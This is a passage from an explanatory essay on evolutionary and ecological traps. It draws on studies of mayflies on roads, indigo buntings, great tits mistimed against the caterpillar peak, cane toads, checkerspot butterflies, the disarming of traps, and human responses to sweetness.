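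Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues also expected insects to be less attracted to the polarising trays in places with more cars, because selection might already have favoured avoiding such surfaces there. They found no clear difference, but they had only one locality at each level of exposure and could easily have missed one.

It is still unknown whether roads, bridges and panels reduce insect populations. Szaz and colleagues thought that the one bridge was unlikely to threaten the Danube's mayflies, but that many such structures along a river might. Ten years later, Forgan and colleagues still described the effect of artificial polarising surfaces on populations as unclear. Counting dead eggs is not enough to measure this effect, because it also depends on how many of the remaining eggs survive. In a population of constant size, only about two of a female's several thousand eggs become breeding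 adults. If larvae compete for food or space, the loss of some eggs may let more of the others survive. Without such competition, losing a tenth of the eggs would mean about a tenth fewer adults in the next generation.

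## What if the cue stays the same but no longer predicts the same thing?

An old cue can fail without any new object in the environment, as the smell of butyric acid did for the tick when deer became scarce. This differs from the case of a mayfly over a road, which is responding to something that did not exist when its response evolved. Failures without a new object are easy to overlook because the place where the animal goes wrong may look just like the places where it used to do well.

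### Three routes to a trap

An evolutionary trap occurs when rapid change makes a formerly useful response to a cue lead animals to a poor choice, even though better ones are available. If the choice is about where to live or breed, biologists call it an ecological trap. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways ecological traps arise.

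A habitat can become worse while the cue that attracts animals to it stays the same. Robertson and Hutto imagine a bird that settles where the leaves are fresh and green, because such places used to have plenty of insects later in the season. If foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide, its leaves stay just as green, so the bird is as likely to settle there as in the unsprayed part. A poor habitat can also become more attractive without getting better, as when asphalt attracts mayflies because it carries the old cue for water. Both changes would happen at once if, for example, the spray also made the leaves glisten and look even fresher.

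In an equal-preference trap, animals choose the worse habitat as often as the better one, and in a severe trap they choose it more often. The sprayed wood is an equal-preference trap if the only alternative is unsprayed wood of the same kind. But if birds had always preferred that kind of wood to a second kind, they would still prefer it after the spraying, even if the second kind was now better. So a trap can be severe even when the cue has not changed.

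Chestnut-collared longspurs, a species of grassland songbird, may be a real example of an unchanged cue. In a study by Lloyd and Martin that Robertson and Hutto review, males arrived at the same time in native grassland and in fields of a non-native plant, and females began laying at the same time in both. The birds therefore seemed to find the two habitats equally attractive. But in the non-native fields, predators took more nests and chicks grew more slowly.

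### Indigo buntings at the forest edge

Indigo buntings are small North American songbirds that nest in shrubs, often where forest meets open ground. They would once have found such places around natural gaps in the forest and on land that fires kept open. Clearings made by people have the same contrast between trees and open ground, but their edges tend to attract more predators.

In *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*, Weldon and Haddad (2005) tested whether extra edge could draw indigo buntings into danger. They used clearings of equal area in eight parts of a South Carolina pine forest. Some were rectangular, while others had projecting wings that gave them 50 per cent more edge. Aimee Weldon's thesis, *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection* (2004), describes the experiment in detail.

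Older males, which can drive younger ones off a territory, made up a larger share of the males in the winged clearings, which suggests that the buntings preferred those clearings. A simple count would not have shown this, because the two kinds of clearing held similar numbers of birds. Males were also more likely to return to a winged clearing the next year (53 per cent of 19 birds, against 28 per cent of 18), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

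The preferred clearings were worse for breeding. Females in the rectangular clearings each raised about 52 per cent more fledglings over the season. Predators caused 84 per cent of nest failures, and nests within 12.5 metres of the edge were at the greatest risk. Weldon suspected that snakes were the main predators, because most of the robbed nests were empty but undamaged. The difference arose in the first half of the season. Later, predators took more nests in the rectangular clearings too, but by then most females there had already raised a brood.

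It is not clear what made the winged clearings attractive. The vegetation was much the same in clearings with and without wings, and the winged ones had no more food. Weldon often saw males singing from the corners where the wings began, and suggests that these corners make good perches for defending a territory. If so, the cue was stronger than usual. Robertson and Hutto accordingly classify the buntings as a case in which both the cue and the danger increased. An ordinary straight edge beside a field is closer to an unchanged cue, but the experiment did not compare such edges with natural ones. The idea that natural openings were safer rests on other evidence that they had few predators.

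The study also did not follow the young after they left the nest or measure how long the adults lived. Males in winged clearings could have had some benefit that counting fledglings would not show, but that benefit would have had to make up for a large loss of young.

### Great tits and the caterpillar peak

The great tit, a common European songbird, feeds its chicks largely on caterpillars, which are abundant in oak woods for only a short time each spring. A female lays about one egg a day and then incubates them, and the chicks need the most food about ten days after hatching. That is about 33 days after the first egg, so a female that starts laying on 20 April needs caterpillars to be most plentiful around 23 May. She has to start laying before she can know when that peak will come, so she relies on early signs of spring to predict it.

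In *Warmer springs lead to mistimed reproduction in great tits (Parus major)*, Visser, van Noordwijk and colleagues (1998) examined 23 years of records from a Dutch population. They found that the birds were not laying any earlier, although natural selection increasingly favoured earlier laying. They concluded that climate change had affected conditions at the time of laying differently from conditions when the chicks needed food.

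The researchers have continued to study this population, which breeds in nest boxes in the Hoge Veluwe National Park. In *Recent natural variability in global warming weakened phenological mismatch and selection*, Visser, Lindner and colleagues (2021) used records from 1973 to 2020 to find the periods when temperature best predicted each event.

| Event | Period in which temperature best predicts it | Effect of 1°C of warming in that period |
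|---|---|---|
| Great tits start laying | 11 March to 20 April | 3.3 days earlier |
| Caterpillars reach their peak | 6 March to 14 May | 6.0 days earlier |

If both periods are one degree warmer, the birds fall behind the caterpillars by almost three more days. Warm weather in late April and May widens the gap further, because it speeds up the caterpillars after most of the birds have committed themselves. These are correlations, so they do not show exactly what the birds sense. But any cue available in early April would have the same weakness, because it cannot predict the weather in May.

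The longer record also changes one of the original findings. Between 1973 and 2020, laying became earlier by about a quarter of a day per year, or 12 days in all. The rate was similar over the first 23 years, but that was too few years to distinguish it from no change. Laying had probably been getting earlier all along, though not fast enough to keep up.

Selection for early laying was strongest around 1998 and has since weakened. Late-spring temperatures rose more slowly after that, so the caterpillar peak stopped moving forward while the birds continued to lay earlier. This doesn't fully explain the weakening, because selection was weaker than it used to be even in years with the same mismatch. Visser and colleagues tested five explanations for this difference, and none accounted for it. They expect the mismatch to grow again. They project that the birds will be almost 15 days late by 2100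 if no policy limits emissions, compared with 5 to 10 days when the mismatch last peaked. If warming stays within 1.5 to 2°C, they project a mismatch of 7 to 9 days.

Early warmth can still be a good guide to the food peak in one wood even when it has become a poor one for the same species in another. At Wytham Woods near Oxford, great tit breeding and the peak in winter moth caterpillars, an important food for the chicks, have both shifted about two weeks earlier since the 1970s, according to *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations*. The average gap between them has not changed, though it varies from year to year.

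Winter moth caterpillars also need to hatch at the right time, as the oak leaves open, but warmer winters caused the eggs to hatch too early. *Phenological mismatch affects individual fitness and population growth in the winter moth* (van Dis, Sieperda and colleagues, 2023) reports a feeding experiment in which this mistiming greatly increased deaths among newly hatched caterpillars.

### When an old response still fits and when it does not

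Climate change can make a cue less informative, or it can change what the cue means without making it less informative. John McNamara and colleagues modelled these effects separately in their 2011 paper, *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes*. Part of the change in fitness comes from how well the cue now predicts the best time to act, and the rest comes from animals responding to the cue in the old way when a different response would be better.

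A simple version shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that harm increases with the square of the error, so that breeding ten days late is four times as harmful as breeding five days late. Let s be the typical error that remains even with the best possible use of the cue (its standard deviation), and let m be the number of days by which the old response now misses the best one. The average harm is then

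s² + m².

The following figures are invented.

| Situation | s | m | Harm with the old response | Harm with the best new response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Food peak comes ten days earlier for the same cue | 5 | 10 | 125 | 25 |
| Cue becomes half as precise | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Food peak comes three days earlier, but the cue becomes more precise | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

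In the second row, the cue is as informative as before, and the birds would do as well as their ancestors if they laid ten days earlier at the same temperature. In the third row, responding differently to this cue can't help, so the birds would need a better cue. In the last row, the birds do better than before even though they respond in the wrong way. McNamara and colleagues likewise found that environmental change could be harmful, neutral or beneficial, depending on how it affected the cue, the best time to act and the link between them.

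At least part of the Dutch great tits' problem belongs in the second row, since females that laid earlier than others in the same spring tended to leave more young. Laying earlier at a given temperature would therefore help, but it would not let the birds predict whether May would be warm.

### Has the great tit population declined?

The Dutch population did not decline over nearly four decades of records, even though late-spring temperatures rose by 3.7°C. Reed, Grøtan and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Growth in a Wild Bird Is Buffered Against Phenological Mismatch* that the population grew no more slowly in years when the birds bred late relative to the caterpillars.

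One reason is that females lay over a longer period than the food peak lasts, so some always miss it. In years when the population as a whole bred early, the earliest females raised fewer young than the later ones, and in years when it bred late, the latest females did worst. The mismatch changed which females did well more than it changed the average number of young raised. This reversal is also evidence that timing itself matters. If early females did better only because they were healthier, they should have done better in both kinds of year.

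The other reason is competition among the young after they leave the nest. Suppose a wood has room for only 100 new breeders a year. If mistiming cuts the number of fledglings from 1,000 to 700, each one's chance of finding a place rises from one in ten to one in seven, and the breeding population stays the same size. These numbers are invented, but Reed and colleagues found that the number of new breeders was unrelated to the number of chicks that had fledged the year before. In their simulations, though, the population still gradually declined over the next century if the mismatch kept growing, and it declined much faster without the effect of competition.

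Winter food may matter as much as timing. Gamelon, Jenouvrier and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting climate signals cascading through levels of biological organization*, projected the size of the same population under high emissions, with two extreme assumptions about beechnuts, which great tits eat in winter. The population declined if beechnut crops shrank, but increased despite the mismatch if the crops grew. A decline could be distinguished from the effects of natural climate variation as early as 2028, but not until 2069 with all other sources of uncertainty included.

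Abundant food can also protect individual broods. *Resource abundance can buffer trophic mismatch in a caterpillar-passerine food-chain* (Weir, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers three bird species at 14 English sites between 2008 and 2023. Mistimed nests of blue tits and great tits were less likely to produce any fledglings, but abundant caterpillars often made up for this. Pied flycatchers bred latest relative to the caterpillars, on average more than 16 days after the best time, yet the mismatch had little effect on them.

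Pied flycatchers in the Netherlands may have fared worse. Their numbers fell in areas where the mismatch with the food peak was large, according to *An Eco-Evolutionary Model for Demographic and Phenological Responses in Migratory Birds*. This suggests a link, but a decline and a mismatch can occur together without one causing the other. Northern wheatears, another migratory songbird, fell about four days behind the warming of spring over 20 years, while their demographic rates declined markedly. Arlt and Pärt (2017) tested for a connection in *Marked reduction in demographic rates and reduced fitness advantage for early breeding* and did not find one.

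### Avoiding something good

Animals can also make the opposite error and avoid a good resource because it lacks the expected cue. In 2007, the ecologists Gilroy and Sutherland called such resources undervalued. Michael Patten and Jeffrey Kelly later proposed the name "perceptual trap" for good habitat that animals avoid after a cue has changed.

One example is the lesser prairie-chicken, a ground-nesting grouse of the southern Great Plains. Ranchers treat its shrubby grassland with a herbicide to grow more grass for cattle. Females avoided the treated land, which had fewer shrubs, but those that nested there laid as many eggs as females on untreated land and nested about as successfully. The taller or denser grass may have hidden their nests in place of the missing shrubs.

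Since the birds did equally well on treated and untreated land, avoiding the treated land would have harmed them only if untreated land ran short, so that some females crowded together or failed to breed. Patten and Kelly's other possible examples are stronger evidence of harm. Spotted towhees and rufous-crowned sparrows tend to avoid small fragments of habitat, even though pairs that nest there have more success because there are fewer snakes.

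This kind of error may be slow to disappear. Animals that enter a harmful habitat leave fewer offspring, so selection can favour those that avoid it. But if no animals enter the good habitat, being willing to use it doesn't affect how many offspring they leave, just as being able to detect poison made no difference at the ancestral pools. The first few animals to move in may also struggle to find mates.

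### What counts as proof of a trap?

Robertson and Hutto require two kinds of evidence to show that a habitat is an ecological trap. Animals must prefer it to another available habitat, or like both equally, and those that settle in it must survive or reproduce less well than they would in the other.

Preference is the harder part to measure. Dominant animals may keep the best places for themselves and force the others to crowd into the rest, so a crowded habitat is not necessarily a preferred one. Better evidence includes which habitat fills up first when migrants arrive, where dominant animals live, and which places animals return to. A habitat whose population stays steady from year to year is also likely to be preferred, since animals use less attractive places mainly when the others are full. Experiments that offer animals a direct choice can avoid many of these complications, but they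 may leave out something that matters in the wild.

Robertson and Hutto applied this standard to 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap or had been cited as examples of one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and five met the whole standard. Eighteen relied on density. Another five used artificial nests, which can show where predators are active but not where a bird would have chosen to nest. One of the eight papers found no trap, because the goldeneye ducks it studied did no worse at the nest sites they preferred.

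These are the five cases that passed.

| Animal | Habitat | Evidence of preference | Harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Asphalt roads | Choice experiment | Eggs die | A new object carried the cue |
| Dragonflies | Pools of crude oil | Choice experiment | Adults get stuck and die | A new object carried the cue |
| Indigo buntings | Clearings with more edge | Older males and returning birds | Fewer fledglings | Both the cue and the danger |
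| Chestnut-collared longspurs | Fields of a non-native plant | Equal arrival dates | More nest predation, slower growth | Probably only the outcome |
| Blackcaps | Plantations of non-native trees | Earlier settlement | More nest predation | The cue, and perhaps the danger |

Robertson and Hutto considered the evidence strong in the first three cases and weak in the other two, whose studies did not repeat the comparison at several sites. Even the first case, that of the mayflies, is open to question because the experiment did not include water as a choice.

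The review shows that, as of 2006, biologists were using the term "trap" far more freely than the evidence allowed. More than one in nine of the suspected traps may still be real, because many of the 45 studies had other aims and did not collect the necessary data. The review also doesn't show how common traps are in nature, because researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem.

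Research on timing has a similar gap. *Strengthening the evidence base for temperature mediated phenological asynchrony* (Samplonius, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) proposed five criteria that a case must meet, and noted that no consistent worldwide analysis had linked temperature and mistiming to their effects on individuals and populations. *Exploring the drivers of variation in trophic mismatches* (Zhemchuzhnikov, Versluijs and colleagues) reviewed long-term bird studies and found no obvious general factor that explained where mismatches occur, partly because the studies measured the timing of food in different ways.

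Robertson and Hutto define a trap by the behaviour of individuals, so a trap can exist without reducing the population. Many of the female great tits laid too late and raised fewer young as a result, but the number of breeding birds stayed the same.

### Which changes do the most damage?

Spoiling habitat that animals already use is more likely to drive a population extinct than adding a new trap beside it. Fletcher and colleagues (2012) reached this conclusion in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, using a model that tracks both population size and the evolution of habitat preference.

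One reason may be that spoiling existing sites puts a larger share of animals in traps than adding the same number of trap sites. Suppose a landscape has 100 equally attractive breeding sites, and each animal leaves an average of 1.4 successors at a good site but 0.4 at a trap site. If people spoil 50 of the sites without changing the cue, half of the animals settle in traps. The average falls to 0.9, and the population shrinks by a tenth each generation. If people instead add 50 equally attractive trap sites to the original 100, only a third of the animals settle in traps. The average is then about 1.07, and the population can still grow.

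This example is much simpler than the model, and its new sites are no more attractive than the old ones. If each new site attracted twice as many animals as an old one, half of the animals would settle in the trap and the average would again be 0.9. A supernormal stimulus could therefore make an added trap as damaging as a spoiled habitat. Using a model of linked populations, Hale, Treml and Swearer similarly found in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (2015) that traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitat, greatly reduced survival or reproduction, and were highly attractive.

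Fletcher and colleagues also found that rapid evolution could save many populations from extinction. In the example, animals that evolved to avoid the added trap would still have all 100 good sites, while those that evolved to avoid the spoiled habitat would have only 50 and would first need some way to tell the spoiled sites from the good ones.

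## Why do some animals escape a trap while others do not?

The same kind of object can trap one species but not another. Mayflies lay their eggs on shiny roads, but many of the dragonflies and damselflies near the test trays in Mexico never used the trays. The behavioural ecologist Andrew Sih argues in *Behavioral responses to human-induced rapid environmental change (HIREC)* that such differences come largely from past environments, which shaped the rules an animal follows in responding to cues, how it acts on unreliable information and how flexible its behaviour is. How well these traits work after a change depends on how closely the new conditions match the old ones. An animal that survives its first response may learn a better one, or its descendants may evolve one.

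### What predicts the first response?

Resemblance to something familiar can protect an animal or harm it. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor and colleagues, 2019), Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against a new predator if it is closely related to one they know. But seabirds eat floating plastic because it gives off dimethyl sulphide, a smell they use to find food. The kind of resemblance that matters depends on the senses an animal uses. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* describes experiments in which bass were drawn to plastic particles that looked like food and carp to particles that smelled like it, while goldfish relied more on testing particles in their mouths.

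Whether an animal escapes a trap also depends on how much harm each kind of error did in the past. Prey that evolved to flee from anything doubtful, because false alarms did them little harm, will be fairly safe from a new predator but will waste effort fleeing from harmless newcomers. Pollack and colleagues distinguish severe traps from moderate ones by considering three options (approach, avoid or ignore). With only two options, ignoring a new predator would count as the same error as approaching it.

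Suppose an animal meets something that could be food or a predator. The payoffs below are invented.

| Action | If it is food | If it is a predator |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | +4 | −96 |
| Ignore | 0 | −20 |
| Avoid | −2 | −2 |

Suppose an animal meets something that has a probability r of being a predator. Approaching it yields 4 − 100r units on average, ignoring it yields −20r, and avoiding it yields −2. The animal should approach when r is below 5 per cent, ignore the thing when r is between 5 and 10 per cent, and avoid it when r is higher. If a new predator looks like things that used to be dangerous 2 per cent of the time, the animal approaches it and loses 96 units. If it looks like things that used to be dangerous 7 per cent of the time, the animal ignores it and loses 20. If avoidance had used up 5 units in the past instead of 2, the animal would have evolved to ignore things with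 a chance of danger between 5 and 25 per cent, and it would fail to avoid more new predators.

Animals that evolved among many kinds of predators are more likely to recognise a new one, while island animals that evolved without predators often ignore signs of danger. Experience during an animal's life can have a similar effect. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* reports that fish previously exposed to chemical alarm cues showed fear at the smell of an unfamiliar predator, while fish kept without those cues did not.

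Hiding from a harmless newcomer can hurt an animal. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled an animal that gains a unit of energy whenever it forages, loses one whenever it hides, and reproduces when it reaches ten. Before anything changes, it uses the best possible threshold for hiding at each level of energy. Then harmless creatures that resemble predators, such as tourists, begin to appear. The animal hides more often and its reserves fall, until it has to forage even when there are signs of danger. Real predators are then more likely to kill it. If the tourists' arrival also halves the number of real predators, the animal can live longer but still produce fewer offspring, because it seldom saves enough energy to breed.

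The model predicts that animals that used to make fewer mistakes can suffer more. If predators were once easy to recognise, prey could hide almost every time they saw something predator-like, with few false alarms. They then hide from a harmless lookalike almost every time too.

Using several cues can protect an animal, because a lookalike that matches one cue may not match another. Salmon, by contrast, depend heavily on smell to find their home stream, and Greggor and colleagues think they are unlikely to learn to use sight instead when pollution interferes with smell. But an additional cue can make a trap worse. Insects steer by the moon at night, and Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017) explain in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* that street lamps resemble the moon, while their light reflected from asphalt resembles a pond. The lamp therefore strengthens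 the false signal of water instead of helping to expose it.

Differences in cue use may not explain much of why some closely related species are trapped more than others. All seven families of flies that Robertson and colleagues caught in their oil trays were attracted to highly polarising surfaces, but distance from water affected them differently. Black flies preferred strong polarisation more when the trays were closer to the water, while non-biting midges preferred it most ten metres away. The distance between a false pond and real water can therefore affect which insects it catches.

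Animals of the same species also differ in how susceptible they are to a trap. *Variation in Social Environment Influences Susceptibility to an Evolutionary Trap* (Pollack, 2021) tested how 532 mosquitofish in groups of two, four or eight responded to unfamiliar foods. Fish in larger groups were more likely to try these foods, including microplastics. They also recovered faster from a simulated bird attack and ate familiar food sooner. Feeding quickly in a group would usually be an advantage in a river without plastic.

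### When can an animal learn its way out?

Almost all animals can learn, but Greggor and colleagues argue that many traps prevent them from learning to correct a bad response. To learn, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its response. Fathead minnows in muddy water, for example, cannot see a new predator well enough to learn about it.

The animal also has to survive its mistake and get another chance. A mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road has none left to lay elsewhere, even if she could learn from the mistake. The bad result must also follow soon enough for the animal to experience it. A female frog may lay in a pond that now dries out early, but she has usually left before her tadpoles die. Finally, the animal must be able to connect the result with the cue. This is hard with an illness caught from another member of the species, because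 it appears days after the contact and many other things have happened in between.

The bats at the cattle troughs met all these conditions, since each attempt to drink from the Perspex failed at once and did them little harm. Cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935, are harder for predators to learn to avoid because they are poisonous enough to kill many of the animals that eat them. But a small toad carries less poison, and northern quolls, small marsupial predators, can survive eating one. The quolls that survive then avoid large toads as well. This learning is easier because many animals, like rats, readily link sickness with a recent taste.

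A result can also be bad for an animal's offspring without feeling bad to the animal. Cape gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which is poor food for their chicks. Learning leads the birds into this trap because the parent gets an easy meal straight away, which strengthens the habit with every trip.

Variable rewards in the past can also delay learning. If a food has always been good on average but unpredictable from day to day, an animal can mistake a lasting decline for a run of bad luck. Greggor and colleagues therefore expect animals to persist longest with a spoiled option if its rewards used to vary a lot. So a varied past does not always prepare an animal for change. Having met many kinds of danger may help it respond to a new one, but unpredictable rewards from a single cue make it harder to notice that the cue has stopped working.

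### The fox that stops digging

An animal that wrongly approaches something gets evidence of its mistake if it survives, while one that wrongly stays away gets little or none. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2018) shows how this affects animals that learn as well as possible.

In the simplest model, a fox comes across burrows that each contain either a rabbit or a badger. It gains one unit from a rabbit and loses one to a badger, but a badger never kills it. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox doesn't know which environment it lives in and starts out treating both as equally likely. Because badgers are three times as common in the bad environment, each badger the fox finds triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides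 those odds by three.

The fox's best strategy is to keep digging after finding one badger, because discovering that the environment is good would benefit it for the rest of its life. But once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, the chance that the environment is bad is 90 per cent, and it should stop digging, which also means it stops learning about the environment.

We can work out how often this happens to a fox in a good environment. Let x be the chance that badgers ever get one ahead of rabbits. Either the first burrow holds a badger, with a chance of 1/4, or it holds a rabbit, with a chance of 3/4, and badgers then have to gain one twice over. This gives

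x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²

and the relevant solution is x = 1/3. Getting two ahead has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. That matches the 11.1 per cent of foxes in the good environment that wrongly believed it was bad after 20 burrows. Only 0.2 per cent of foxes in the bad environment made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and keeps finding badgers.

In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at the burrow before it digs, and badgers tend to be louder than rabbits. They are much louder in the good environment but only slightly louder in the bad one, so the fox has to learn how much noise is safe. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in the good environment thought it was probably bad, while 4.5 per cent of those in the bad environment thought it was probably good. These foxes can still recover, because they can learn a little about their environment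 from the sounds alone. But an unlucky fox stops digging at burrows with middling noise, where digging would correct its mistake fastest.

In the model, any rule that made the foxes more optimistic would do worse on average. The pessimism of a minority is a by-product of the rule that works best for the population. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that something similar contributes to human anxiety disorders, and point out that exposure therapy works by making people take the risks they have been avoiding.

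The environment in the model never changes, so the model probably overestimates how well the foxes would do. If badgers were common for years and then disappeared, nearly all the foxes would already have stopped digging. In the version without sounds, those foxes would never learn that the badgers had gone. Animals that flee from tourists have the same problem, because an animal that always flees cannot learn that it would have been safe to stay.

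How readily an animal tries things it distrusts also depends on the conditions its ancestors lived in. Species that evolved among many poisonous prey should seldom sample new prey, even when it is edible. Sampling should be most common in species whose ancestors could sample fairly safely, and whose options changed in value slowly enough for experience to remain useful for a while.

### When can a population evolve its way out?

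Natural selection can correct a response that no individual could learn to correct. For this to happen, some animals must already respond differently, and their offspring must inherit the difference. The population also has to last until the better response becomes common.

Suppose that 10 animals in a population of 1,000 have an inherited tendency to avoid a new trap. Each leaves 1.2 successors on average, while each of the others leaves 0.9. The population shrinks to about 355 after 14 generations, then starts to grow as avoiders become more common. If the others leave only 0.5 successors each, the population falls to about 44 after seven generations. It would recover on average, but one bad winter could wipe it out first. With no avoiders at the start, the population would die out in both cases unless a suitable mutation arose in time. Berger-Tal and Blumstein (2025) warn that people alter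 habitats so fast that many wild populations may disappear before they can adapt through natural selection.

The cue must also still carry some information, or the animal must have another cue to use. Trimmer and colleagues calculated how much the animal in their model would regain by evolving the best possible thresholds for a world with tourists. When tourists that looked just like predators were common, they reduced its reproductive success by about 75 per cent. With the new thresholds, the loss was still more than 60 per cent. Since no threshold can separate perfect lookalikes, most of the recovery would have to come from a better way of telling tourists from predators.

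Red-bellied black snakes that live alongside cane toads are one of the clearest cases of a population evolving a better response. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Ben Phillips and Richard Shine (2006) compared snakes from places with and without toads. Snakes from places with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to their poison. Learning does not seem to explain the difference, because the researchers tried to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey and failed. Repeated small doses of poison also did not make snakes more resistant. The change had taken fewer than 23 snake generations. Because the study compared places rather than following one population over time, other differences between the places could have contributed, but the two laboratory tests rule out the most obvious alternatives.

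The snakes could evolve this way because they can tell toads from the frogs they normally eat. A snake that refuses toads therefore loses little other food.

Selection can also lead a population into a trap, as it did with Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes a population in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a European weed, ribwort plantain. Caterpillars survived better on plantain than on the native plant where females had traditionally laid their eggs, and the butterflies evolved a preference for plantain until they depended on it completely. When the grazing stopped, tall grass grew up and shaded the plantain, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, died. The native plant was still there and suitable, but the females no longer laid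 on it, and the population went extinct. Butterflies that used the native plant later recolonised the meadow.

While the cattle were there, selection worked normally. Plantain was the better plant, and females that preferred it left more young. But no generation had experienced a meadow with plantain and no grazing, and by the time the grazing stopped, the population had lost the variation that could have saved it.

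It is hard to say how often animals escape traps through learning or evolution. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, describe the roles of both as unclear and poorly documented. They also found that about half of the species known to be in traps are threatened with extinction, compared with 12 per cent of bird species and 20 per cent of mammal species. Traps may partly explain the difference, but biologists also pay more attention to rare species and so are more likely to discover their traps.

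### Disarming traps

People can sometimes remove the misleading cue. According to Robertson and Blumstein, male jewel beetles went back to mating with females after a brewer stopped putting small bumps on its beer bottles.

Florida has tried the same approach with sea turtles on a much larger scale. Since the early 2000s, its wildlife agency has encouraged towns to use longer-wavelength lamps, which Robertson and Blumstein describe as invisible to turtles, and to point other lights downwards. More than 83 coastal municipalities adopted its recommendations, and the power company refitted over 1,000 street lights. Counts of green turtle nests have risen a hundredfold with these and other conservation efforts. The lamps probably explain only part of this rise, because green turtles take decades to mature, so few of the extra nests can have been made by turtles that darker beaches saved as hatchlings.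 Darker beaches could have had a quicker effect on adult females, which avoid coming ashore on lit beaches.

If the cue has to stay, people can add a better option nearby to compete with it. Bridges need lamps for safety, so Egri, Száz and colleagues (2017) used other lamps to try to keep the mayflies over the water (*Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges*). They hung two 50-watt LED floodlights from a bridge on each of two Danube tributaries, the Ipoly and the Rába. The lights hung three metres below the road and faced downstream, towards the arriving females.

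The swarming lasted about an hour on each test evening. During that time the researchers switched the floodlights off three times, for three to six minutes, and photographed the nearest street lamps about three times a minute. While the floodlights were on, almost no mayflies left the river. The first two times the floodlights went off, the swarm moved to the street lamps within minutes, and one photograph from the Rába showed 1,620 insects around one lamp. The third switch-off had little effect because the swarming was almost over. The researchers counted 32,498 mayflies in the photographs from the Ipoly and 47,072 in those from the Rába, though many insects must appear in more than one picture.

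Egri and colleagues switched the lights on and off, so their results are strong evidence that the lights kept the mayflies over the river, even though each site had only one main test evening. The evidence that more eggs survived is weaker, because nobody counted eggs or larvae. Some mayflies at the bottom of the swarm got stuck on the water, though they would at least have laid their eggs in the right place. The lights could also attract fish, birds and bats that feed on the mayflies, so the researchers recommend using them only while the mayflies are swarming.

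Polarising filters were not worth adding to the floodlights, even though the polarised torch beam had strongly attracted mayflies over the Danube. A polarising filter blocks at least half of a lamp's light, and in an earlier test, a polarised lamp 0.43 times as bright as an unpolarised one attracted only 1.2 times as many mayflies.

When a good habitat lacks the cue that animals expect, managers can add it. Some have broadcast attractive signals in good areas to draw animals away from poor ones. This also helps animals that would otherwise never try the good habitat and so never learn that it is good.

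The remaining possibility is to leave the cue alone and restore the conditions it used to indicate. Young African penguins swim to cold water rich in plankton, where sardines and anchovies used to be plentiful, but overfishing has emptied many of these places. Experimental fishing closures improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised population growth by up to 1 per cent a year. The South African population has been shrinking by 5.6 per cent a year, so closures on that scale would slow the decline without stopping it.

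## Do human appetites and social habits fail in the same way?

People rely on cues as other animals do, and have changed their surroundings more than any other species has. Mismatch is therefore a popular explanation for human behaviour, but the evidence for it varies widely from case to case.

| Cue | Target | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Energy, when food was scarce | Sugar is cheap and plentiful, and some sweeteners contain no energy |
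| Growing up together | A brother or sister | Some unrelated children grow up together |
| Meeting another person | Someone who may return a favour | Some meetings are anonymous and will never be repeated |

### Sweetness and energy

Fruit and honey taste sweet because they contain sugar, which supplies energy. Newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids to water, so they don't have to learn the preference from eating sweet food. Comparisons between species support the idea that the taste exists because of diet. Peihua Jiang and colleagues (2012) examined 12 species of carnivorous mammals and found that seven had lost a working version of a gene needed to taste sugar. Those seven live almost entirely on meat, and different mutations had disabled the gene in different lineages.

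A calorie-free sweetener is a lookalike because it carries the cue without the energy. A sugary drink supplies the energy its sweetness indicates, so it is not a lookalike. But the value of that energy has changed, since it helps a hungry forager but can harm someone who already eats enough.

Calorie-free sweeteners seem to do less harm than sugar. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily drink for 18 months, without telling them whether it contained sugar or a calorie-free sweetener. Children who received the sugary drink gained an average of 7.4 kilograms, compared with 6.4 kilograms for those who received the sweetened one without calories. The difference suggests that the second group did not fully make up for the missing energy by eating more. A 2025 European trial called SWEET followed 341 overweight adults who had recently lost weight. After a year, those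 who used sweeteners in a low-sugar diet had kept off about 1.6 kilograms more than those who did not.

Eating more sweet foods does not appear to increase the appetite for sweetness. In the Sweet Tooth trial, which Eva Čad and colleagues presented in 2025, 180 adults ate diets with few, some or many sweet foods for six months. At the end, the groups did not differ in how much they liked sweet tastes, how much they ate or how much they weighed.

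Sugar adds to weight mainly by adding energy. Lisa Te Morenga and colleagues (2013) combined the results of controlled trials and found that adults who cut down on sugar lost about 0.8 kilograms. When researchers replaced sugar with other carbohydrates that supplied the same energy, weight did not change.

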